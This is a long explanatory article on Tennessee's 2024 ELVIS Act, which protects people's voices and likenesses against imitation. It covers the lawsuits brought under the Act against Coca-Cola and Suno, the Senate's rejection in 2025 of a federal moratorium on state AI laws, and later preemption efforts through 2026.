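# Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

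## What the ELVIS Act says and how courts are testing it

The ELVIS Act is a 2024 Tennessee statute that gives every person a property right in their own voice. People can sue anyone who publishes an imitation of their voice without permission and, in some cases, the distributor of the software that produced it. The full name is the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, and the initials honor Elvis Presley, who lived in Memphis. The Act gained national importance in 2025, when the US Senate considered a moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. By November 2026, plaintiffs had relied on the statute in at least three lawsuits, one against Coca-Cola and two against the AI music company Suno.

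The Act extends the right of publicity, a person's legal right, set mainly by state law, to control certain uses of their name, image or voice. A singer whose face appears on a cereal box without permission would traditionally sue under this right. Deepfakes are synthetic audio, images or video that realistically show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Because making one no longer takes a skilled mimic or a studio, the right now matters to many more people. Congress has not created a general federal right against such imitations, though the NO FAKES bill would, so protection varies by state. Federal law can also override, or preempt, state rights. The Copyright Act already preempts those equivalent to copyright, and Congress could preempt more.

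### From the 1984 law to the 2024 Act

A dispute over Elvis Presley's image shaped Tennessee's first publicity statute. Presley died in 1977, and in 1980 a federal appeals court held in *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors Etc.* that a celebrity's publicity right in Tennessee ended at death. The legislature reversed that result with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness (a recognizable representation of a person's appearance) and let heirs inherit it. The act did not list voice, and it mostly covered advertising and solicitation, so it had little bearing on someone who released a song without using it to advertise anything.

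In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and the Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before Universal Music Group, the company behind both singers, got streaming services to remove it. Copyright was hard to use against this kind of track because a recording's copyright covers only that recording, and section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets others make a new recording that only imitates its sound. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court had written, "A voice is not copyrightable."

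The music industry took the problem to the Tennessee legislature, which acted quickly. According to DataGuidance's *Tennessee*, House Bill 2091 was introduced in the House on January 24, 2024, passed there on March 4 and passed the Senate on March 7. Governor Bill Lee signed it on March 21 as Public Chapter 588, and it took effect on July 1. *PHOTOS*, the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of Tennessee, described the law as protecting songwriters, performers and other music professionals from the misuse of AI. The enacted text never uses the words "artificial intelligence", which matters a good deal in the first lawsuit.

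### Three grounds of liability

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) amends the 1984 law in three pages. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Everyone has the right, famous or not. Liability can arise in three ways.

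| Ground | Conduct | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising clause | Using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, raise funds or solicit purchases, without prior consent | The use is a knowing one |
| Publication clause | Publishing, performing, distributing, transmitting or otherwise making someone's voice or likeness available to the public | The defendant knows that the person did not authorize the use |
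| Tool provision | Distributing or offering a technology or service whose primary purpose or function is producing a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness | The defendant knows that the person did not authorize making that photograph, voice or likeness available |

The advertising clause is largely the 1984 law with "voice" added. The publication clause is the larger change because it requires no sale, advertisement or profit. Summaries tend to miss this. AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the Act as a protection against unauthorized commercial use, which is true only of the advertising clause. However, the publication clause covers voice and likeness but not names, and this limit matters for one of the suits against Suno.

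Newspapers, broadcasters and similar outlets that ran someone else's infringing advertisement used to be liable only if they knew about the unauthorized use. Under the ELVIS Act, they are also liable if they reasonably should have known. The legislature also added individuals to the statute's definition of a "person", which had listed firms and other organizations, so that a lone uploader can clearly be sued.

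If a company, such as a record label, has an exclusive recording contract with an artist or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings, either the company or the artist may sue. The text does not require the company to get the artist's agreement first.

The right lasts for ten years after a person's death, then continues until someone proves that the heirs or other holders made no commercial use of it for two years. Under the 2024 Act, the commercial availability of a recording or film counts as use if the person is readily identifiable in it. The right may therefore last indefinitely if a singer's albums stay on a streaming service, which is important for the estates of Presley and of Johnny Cash, who died in 2003.

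The Act's remedies come mainly from the older statute. A court can issue an injunction, order the seizure or destruction of infringing material, and award the plaintiff's actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the use. Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor, which in Tennessee carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. This criminal penalty predates the 2024 Act and applies to unauthorized use as the liability subsection defines it. Since that subsection now contains all three grounds, the penalty arguably extends to a fan who posts a cloned song. It is less clear that distributing a tool counts as a "use."

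The exceptions cover five kinds of use:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of a person as themselves in a film or other audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to create, and does create, a false impression that it is an authentic recording in which the person took part
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these works

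All five exceptions apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, which makes them nearly circular. A court still has to decide whether the Constitution protects a particular parody, and if it does, the parodist would have won without the exception. The list probably has some value in showing judges what the legislature meant to exempt, but it gives a defendant little certainty before trial.

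### A cloned song, worked through

In this invented example, Mara Dell is a living Nashville singer with a record contract. Tom, a fan, opens DellVox, an app that does nothing except sing in Dell's voice. He makes a new song, "Night Bus," and posts it, free, to a streaming site. His friend Ana gets a similar result from Songmill, a general music generator, by describing the kind of singer she wants. Dell approved none of this.

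Tom is clearly liable under the publication clause because he made Dell's voice available to the public knowing that she had not agreed. He is liable even though he earned nothing, and labeling the song as AI-generated does not change that because the clause does not require deception. If he uses "Night Bus" to sell T-shirts, the advertising clause also applies. His only real defense is the First Amendment, and that defense would be stronger if the song were a joke about Dell than if it were a substitute for her next single.

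The maker of DellVox falls under the tool provision because the app's only function is producing one identifiable person's voice, and the maker knows that Dell did not authorize it. If the app offered 500 singers' voices instead, its primary function would be imitating singers in general. A court would then have to decide whether to look at the app as a whole or at each voice model inside it, since each model is also "software". The text does not settle this question, which matters a great deal because commercial cloning services usually offer many voices.

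The tool provision probably doesn't cover Songmill, because the company's primary purpose is making songs. It is less clear whether the publication clause applies. Songmill delivered a sound like Dell's voice to Ana, but sending a file to one customer may not count as making it available "to the public", and the company may not have known whose voice the file resembled. A letter from Dell's lawyers would change what Songmill knows about that song, but it is unclear whether the letter would also give the company knowledge about later songs.

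The same goes for the streaming site once Dell complains, unless Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects it. Section 230 shields websites from most liability for what users post, but not from intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property.

Dell first has to show that the voice is "readily identifiable" as hers. The statute does not specify to whom, whereas Illinois's publicity law refers to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener. A devoted fan and a casual radio listener could easily disagree about whether the voice in "Night Bus" is identifiable as Dell's.

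### Human imitators and the Johnny Cash suit

The Act's definition of "voice" does not limit simulations to those made by machines. A singer in a Johnny Cash tribute act at a Nashville bar makes a sound that people readily identify as Cash's, and on a literal reading of the publication clause, the singer "performs" Cash's voice without his heirs' permission. The governor presented the law as a response to AI, but this reading extends it well beyond AI.

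Supporters of the Act can answer that suits over human sound-alikes are much older than AI. In *Midler*, Bette Midler's manager turned down an advertising agency, which then hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial. The court let Midler sue. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court upheld most of a verdict for Tom Waits over an imitation in a radio advertisement for corn chips. Both cases were about advertising, but the Act's publication clause isn't limited to advertising. Tribute singers would very likely have a good First Amendment defense if they could afford to make it in court.

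The John R. Cash Revocable Trust, which controls the singer's publicity rights, sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* reports that the trust is seeking damages and an injunction over a college football commercial that began airing that August. GW Law says the song is "Go the Distance," performed by Shawn Barker, a Cash tribute singer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the trust alleges that an agency working for Coca-Cola hired the tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible. The trust licenses Cash's work for advertising and broadcasts, but says nobody asked its permission for this ad. The Music Network notes that the trust does not allege that anyone used AI.

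IP & Media Law Updates' *Did Coca-Cola Walk the Line or Did it Violate Johnny Cash's Right* notes that the trust added a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection law to its ELVIS Act claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Soundalike Ad* (2025), the trust's lawyers argue that the commercial misleads people into thinking that Cash's voice endorses the brand. Coca-Cola answered the complaint in May 2026.

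This is close to the most favorable case a plaintiff could bring over human imitation. A national advertisement fits the advertising clause, and hiring a professional Cash imitator makes it hard to argue that the resemblance was accidental. The defendant probably has more room to dispute whether listeners hear Cash in particular or just a deep country baritone. A win for the trust would establish that a human performance can be a "simulation". It would do little to clarify how the act applies to the singer in the bar, because the trust does not need the publication clause to win.

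### "Primary purpose" and the Presley suit

The legislature left "primary purpose or function" undefined. A narrow reading lets a developer avoid liability by adding more voices, or by building a general generator that happens to clone singers well. A broad reading that emphasizes "function" could expose ordinary audio software that some customers misuse. The best argument for the narrow reading is that the legislature chose the word "primary" for a reason. The Supreme Court made a similar choice in copyright law in 1984, when it protected the makers of home video recorders because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Under the narrow reading, singers can still use the publication clause against whoever releases the imitation.

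On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno, whose product turns written prompts into finished songs with vocals, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings made with Suno and describe the voice on them as "readily identifiable" as Presley's, using the statute's own wording (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Besides their ELVIS Act claim, they bring a claim under Tennessee's common-law (judge-made) right of publicity and copyright claims over 859 works, some of which belong to a separate group of song owners. They want damages, an injunction, a full record of the training data, and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in datasets.

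Suno responded in a statement that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that it works with outside companies to screen the audio and lyrics users upload (quoted in Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). The plaintiffs offer their recordings as evidence that these safeguards fail.

Press accounts describe a claim under the Act without identifying a specific clause. The tool provision looks like a poor fit on the reported facts, because Suno makes songs in practically any style and Presley's voice is only one of a huge number of possible outputs. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that "function" includes anything the system does reliably, and then explain what "primary" means under that reading. The publication clause better suits a claim based on a collection of recordings, but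 it raises the same questions as the Songmill example above about who made the voice available and what the company knew. Suno's filters are evidence for both sides. They support its position that imitation is not the product's purpose, but they also suggest that the company knew users would try it and that artists had not agreed. If the court decides the case on the publication clause, the meaning of "primary purpose" will remain unclear.

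The demand for damages may shift the case's focus entirely from the Act to copyright. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that Presley's rights holders and Eminem's, who filed a separate suit, are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, which are set by statute and don't require proof of actual loss. Tennessee's publicity law offers actual damages and profits, so a demand for statutory damages has to rest on the copyright claims. Those claims could settle, or dominate the trial, before a judge says much about the voice claims.

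### Jason Isbell's class action and the copyright problem

Suno was already facing a different sort of publicity suit. Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on August 31 in Massachusetts, where Suno has its headquarters. It contains no copyright claims. Isbell, an Americana singer-songwriter, lives in Tennessee. The musicians' sixth count pleads the ELVIS Act under the law's former title, the Tennessee Personal Rights Protection Act, which the legislature deleted in 2024. The count cites the code sections that the ELVIS Act amended and describes the law as covering voice, which the ELVIS Act added. The complaint mentions the tool provision only once, "to the extent pled", in a list of state rules that might need separate treatment in a class action. So this case is also unlikely to clarify "primary purpose".

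The musicians allege that Suno built a product that treats names as retrieval keys. They say that typing only "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth", with a matching description and a picture of a smoky room. They also say that typing only "Buddy Guy" produced Chicago blues with vocals that, to them, evoke his. They claim that Suno used their identities both in the name-based product and by extracting their characteristics during training. Suno has said publicly that it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata and that its filters block prompts containing them.

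Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, considers the Presley case narrower and more concrete because a court can play the recordings. The Tennessee text supports that view. A song that merely evokes Forsyth may not contain his "readily identifiable" voice, and because the publication clause does not cover names, a claim about name prompts has to rely on the advertising clause. The musicians would need to show that Suno used their names to advertise or to solicit purchases. They point to affiliate marketers who they say promote the service by evoking particular artists. They also cite *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025). In that case, a federal judge in New York, applying state law, found it enough at the pleading stage to allege that an AI voice company had used people's identities in online tutorials and investor presentations.

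Copyright preemption is an issue in both Suno cases. Suno can argue that the plaintiffs are really objecting to the copying of recordings, so federal copyright law overrides their state claims. Isbell and the others reply that a person's identity is not a work of authorship, that performers keep their identity rights even when a label owns the recordings, and that Congress left states free to protect people, as distinct from works. Precedent is mixed. In *Landham v. Lewis Galoob Toys* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, held that copyright law did not displace an actor's publicity claim, though he lost on other grounds. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected a singer's claim over her voice because the defendant had used a licensed recording of it.

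The argument about labels also bears on the licensing deals that Warner Music Group and others have been making with AI companies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, because a label's permission to use a recording might not cover the performer's identity. The ELVIS Act seems to favor Isbell on this point. It allows labels to enforce an artist's right, but its publication clause requires authorization from the individual.

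News coverage up to early December 2026 reports filings in all three suits but no ruling on what the 2024 text means. The cases are in federal courts in Tennessee, California and Massachusetts, which fall under different appeals courts and could interpret the statute differently. Only the Tennessee Supreme Court can give a final interpretation, and none of the plaintiffs filed in a Tennessee state court.

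## How the Senate dropped the AI moratorium in 2025

In May 2025, ten months after the ELVIS Act took effect, House Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws that might have made parts of the act unenforceable. They added it to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans and which Republican leaders wanted to send him by July 4. The moratorium went through several drafts in about seven weeks, and the wording of the last one was a major reason it failed.

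### The House ban

Fortune (2025) reported in mid-May that under the House text, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have lasted ten years, bound every state directly and covered both existing and new laws. The House proposed no federal rules to replace the state laws.

Under the moratorium, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits. They could also enforce generally applicable laws, meaning laws that treat AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job. The House also exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Otherwise, state laws could not impose any substantive requirement on AI systems, including civil liability.

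The ELVIS Act's three grounds of liability are all civil, so their survival would have depended mostly on whether a court considered them generally applicable. The advertising clause almost certainly is, since it treats an old photograph on a cereal box the same way as a deepfake. There is also a good case for the publication clause, which never mentions AI and seems to cover human imitators. The tool provision is harder to classify. Its wording covers any technology or service, but few products other than AI generators exist mainly to produce a particular person's voice or likeness. Tennessee would have relied on the broad wording, while a voice-cloning company would have argued that the provision in effect targets AI.

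Because unauthorized use is a misdemeanor in Tennessee, the moratorium's criminal exception might have let a prosecutor charge a fan over a cloned song while the singer could not sue. The exception would have protected the tool provision least, because the criminal penalty may not cover it.

It is also debatable whether the ban covered private lawsuits. The text restricted what a state may "enforce", and the ELVIS Act relies mainly on lawsuits by individuals and record companies. But the text also mentioned civil liability, which suggests the drafters had private suits in mind.

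### Cruz's broadband condition

The Senate could not easily pass the House version. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, senators can object to provisions in such a bill that are not really about the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was clearly open to that objection.

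Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes the text his committee released on June 5. The text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. For ten years, the Commerce Department could withhold this money from states "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models.

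In theory, then, Tennessee could have kept the whole ELVIS Act by turning the money down. Split evenly, the $500 million came to only $10 million per state. But Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, warned that a loophole also put the program's existing $42 billion at risk, more than 80 times the $500 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found on June 22 that Cruz's version satisfied the Byrd Rule (ML Strategies, 2025). The dispute over the $42 billion continued. The parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, and Cruz limited the condition to the new $500 million, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) dates the approval of a narrower version to June 27.

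By then the ELVIS Act had itself become an issue. Cruz insisted to Privacy Daily that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Yet his latest draft still protected only laws that imposed no substantive requirement on AI systems, and it listed "civil liability" as such a requirement. His assurance was reasonable for the advertising clause but too strong for the tool provision, whose only effect is to make distributors of certain technology liable.

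### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the moratorium's leading Republican critics. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal that cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release from Cantwell's side of the committee, quotes the exemption clause. The clause exempted generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive business practices, child sexual abuse material and children's online safety. It also listed "rights of publicity" and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness".

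The ELVIS Act is plainly a right-of-publicity law, so it seems to be on the list of exempted laws. But the same clause allowed those laws to address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, and only to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes.

Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the condition defeated the carve-out. They wrote that laws like the ELVIS Act probably do place a disproportionate burden on AI, because they target AI systems and their outputs almost exclusively. They also considered a reading more favorable to these laws, in which the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law. They rejected it partly because a comma separated the condition from the whole list, but that comma is missing from the clause as Cantwell's office printed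 it, which weakens that argument. Their stronger reason was that common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, so a condition attached only to common law would have had almost no effect.

But Arnold and Bullock were too sweeping about the Act as a whole. The advertising clause would very likely have survived the moratorium because it does not target AI. The suit that Johnny Cash's trust filed against Coca-Cola that November, for example, concerns a human singer. The publication clause probably would have survived too, at least against a person who posts an imitation. An AI company sued under that clause would have had a stronger defense, since it could argue that the burden of policing voices falls mainly on AI companies.

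The tool provision was in real danger, and its survival would have depended on what "disproportionate" means. If a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, the provision would probably have failed, because nearly all of the burden falls on AI. If the court compared the burden with the law's purpose, Tennessee would have had a much better case. The legislature wanted to stop apps like the hypothetical DellVox, which does nothing but imitate one singer without her permission, so a heavy burden on such an app is hardly excessive. But the condition said "undue *or* disproportionate", so a company would have had to show only one of the two.

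Arnold and Bullock expected that anyone facing enforcement could sue to block it. Even if Tennessee had won, the litigation might have taken a few years, which would have used up much of a five-year pause.

Supporters of the deal thought these fears were exaggerated. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption. It predicted that states would stretch "generally applicable" to cover laws that really regulate AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Reason, also thought the longer exemption made Blackburn's preferred laws safer. That is plausible for child-safety and publicity laws written in general terms. Neither explained how a provision whose costs fall almost entirely on AI companies would pass a test of disproportionate burden.

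### The arguments over a pause

The main argument for the moratorium was about compliance costs. State legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills, and supporters expected companies to face conflicting rules. In a summary quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), Cruz objected to letting one state "set AI rules for the entire country". Others said conflicting rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, a Bloomberg story, names Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the backers, along with the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

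R Street called the 1,000 state AI measures "laws", but most were only bills, and many bills never pass. Reason put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. That is still a lot for a small company to follow, and supporters of the moratorium could fairly say that waiting would make the problem worse.

More seriously, Cruz's version might not have removed the patchwork of state AI laws, because states could refuse the money and keep their laws. Those with the most ambitious AI rules and the largest budgets, such as California, had the least reason to accept. The bill also contained no national standard, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that it created "a single national standard for AI".

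The lack of a federal replacement was also the opponents' best argument. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, told StateScoop that he might have accepted some preemption if Congress had first passed a substantive federal standard. He called it "completely unreasonable" to remove state protections in return for a promise of future legislation.

State officials of both parties also opposed the moratorium. In May, 40 attorneys general signed a letter calling the House ban "irresponsible" and "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, sent their own letter. On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill but wrote, in a passage quoted by Gross, that this part "threatens to undo all the work states have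 done" against the misuse of AI.

Bill Lee, who had signed the ELVIS Act, was one of the 17 governors. Their letter used Arkansas and Utah as its examples and did not mention his law.

### The last two days

On Sunday evening the compromise looked likely to hold, and Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the new exemptions. On Monday, critics from very different camps attacked it. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to websites' existing legal shield. She argued that social media companies could use the burden condition against thousands of pending lawsuits over harm to children.

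The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects many of the other objections. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, thought the compromise was worse than the original in one respect, because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test. Songwriters of North America, which represents some of the people Blackburn wanted to protect, said the text would weaken "existing and future essential protections for creators". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the loophole reached "even the ELVIS Act". On the right, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis described a "semi-truck sized" loophole for tech companies. More than 130 organizations, many of them focused on child safety, signed a joint letter against the deal.

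Late on Monday, less than two days after announcing the deal, Blackburn abandoned it. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large tech companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had co-sponsored, and an online privacy framework. She did not say which words had changed her mind, and according to StateScoop she gave Politico no further explanation.

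She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole section. In floor remarks reported in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she said the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She listed bills it had failed to pass, including the NO FAKES Act, and credited the states with acting instead.

Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", though Trump had said nothing about it in public. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, a republished Ars Technica report, quotes Cruz as saying that the deal had protected children and creative artists but that "outside interests opposed that deal". He then supported Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North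 Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted against it.

The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Trump signed it on July 4.

### Did the ELVIS Act sink the moratorium?

There is good evidence that the ELVIS Act mattered. Bloomberg reported that Blackburn had raised concerns about the law before the vote, and the compromise closely matched those concerns by naming rights of publicity and voice. Senators from other states also worried about how the moratorium would affect the Act. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who favored the moratorium, told Privacy Daily that she would probably stay with Cruz if he was right that it left laws like the ELVIS Act alone. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was waiting for Blackburn and Cruz to settle the same question. Blackburn explained the vote a week later in *On AI,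 Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025), and the ELVIS Act was her first example of a state law worth protecting.

Her reasons for withdrawing point at least as much to child safety. The two federal measures in her statement were about children and privacy. She added the NO FAKES Act, the closest federal equivalent to Tennessee's law, only in the later article and in her floor speech. Gross reports that she backed off because the compromise fell short of the Kids Online Safety Act. The coalition that pressed her on Monday also consisted mostly of child-safety and consumer groups, although musicians' organizations took part.

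The vote count also weakens the claim. Democrats held 47 seats, so if all of them voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed it before the compromise. Hawley had promised to try to strip it from the bill, and Paul objected to federal interference in state policy. On June 30, after the compromise became public, Gross listed Jerry Moran of Kansas alongside Hawley and Johnson as likely votes against the moratorium. With Paul, that makes four without Blackburn, and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the final amendment, would have made five. None of them needed the ELVIS Act as a reason to oppose the moratorium. Some Republicans were also worried about losing broadband grants.

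This count is not conclusive. Senators can change their minds, especially on a bill the president wants within days, and a deal that kept Blackburn might have won back one or two of the others. Without her, Cruz had very little chance. The ELVIS Act probably helped make Blackburn an opponent and shaped the compromise, and the burden condition probably destroyed that compromise by alarming both child-safety groups and musicians. The moratorium might well have lost a close vote anyway.

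### Reading the 99–1 vote

The Senate was much more divided over the moratorium than the final vote showed. Less than a week before the vote, Lummis had said she was "more interested in the moratorium" than in states' rights on this issue. Chuck Grassley of Iowa was leaning toward supporting it, and Steve Daines of Montana saw good arguments on both sides. All three and Cruz, who wrote the moratorium, voted to remove it.

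The procedure helps explain why Republicans supported Blackburn's amendment. After the deal collapsed, Cruz proposed adopting it by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Axios (2025) reports that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. By then the amendment was going to pass, so a Republican who voted no would have gained nothing and gone on record against their own governor or attorney general in the middle of an all-night session.

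The Senate also never voted on the compromise, so nobody knows how many votes it would have received. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists it as Amendment 2602, offered by Cruz on Blackburn's behalf and then withdrawn. The amendment that passed removed the entire section, including the $500 million, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for the ELVIS Act or against preemption in general.

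The vote shows that almost no senator would publicly defend this moratorium once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Cruz had given up. That kept it out of the bill but did not end support for the idea. Inside Privacy quoted Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose House committee had produced the original ban, as saying afterward, "We're still gonna work it". He hoped to get "state preemption in the end".

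## Blackburn, Cruz and federal AI law after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption spent the rest of 2025 looking for other ways to achieve it. In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell federal agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. In November, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December, and Trump then acted without Congress.

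### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law or preempt it by executive order, so the order relies on lawsuits and control of federal money.

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers can argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026.

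The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list were to lose access to their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the federal broadband money left over once a state has paid for its networks. Cruz had tried to write a similar condition into the budget bill. Trump also told other agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce one.

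The order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but only from the preemption bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. The exemptions don't restrict the task force or the funding conditions. Publicity rights are not on the list, although the advisers could add other topics.

Trump showed little sign of having the ELVIS Act in mind. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. The commerce secretary had to list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, and the ELVIS Act does neither.

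But the task force can challenge any state AI law that conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, which is a much looser test. If it challenged the ELVIS Act, it would probably start with the tool provision, because that provision can make an app maker in another state liable, and Trump complained that states regulate beyond their borders. The grant condition would do little to limit enforcement, since singers and record companies do most of it. Even if Tennessee promised not to prosecute anyone, private parties such as Johnny Cash's trust could still sue.

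### New preemption proposals in Congress

The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes a plan to broadly preempt existing state AI laws and leave "light-touch" federal regulation to existing agencies. Unlike the House Republicans who wrote the 2025 moratorium, the White House proposed some federal protections alongside preemption, including a law against unauthorized digital replicas. The NO FAKES bill uses that term for realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or visual likeness. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement from the record labels' trade group, cites the White House recommendation as support for the bill.

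The framework therefore helped singers in general, but its effect on the tool provision was less clearly favorable. The White House also recommended that states not penalize AI developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. A voice-cloning company would surely cite that principle if Congress adopted it. Tennessee could answer that the tool provision punishes the company for its own decision to distribute an app built to copy a particular person.

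In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft limiting preemption to three years. In 2025, the House had wanted ten years, and Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on five. A shorter period makes it easier for states to accept preemption while Congress works on permanent rules, but it does not settle which laws are exempt, the issue over which the 2025 compromise collapsed.

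By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any general preemption of state AI laws. The ELVIS Act remained fully in force.

### Blackburn's own program

Blackburn had said in 2025 that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state laws. She and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the bill in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger bill, but the House never voted on it. In December 2025, House Republicans produced their own version, which left out the duty of care and added broad preemption of state laws. The Senate had still not taken up the new bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*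 (2026).

In late October 2025, Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company's Gemma model had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not support it. She called this defamation, not a harmless "hallucination", the usual term for false statements that a model generates. She also accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives.

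Google replied publicly that it had built Gemma for developers and never meant it as a consumer tool for factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface. This made the public less likely to encounter such an answer but did not make the model more accurate. The ELVIS Act would not have helped Blackburn, since a false written statement about someone uses neither their voice nor their likeness.

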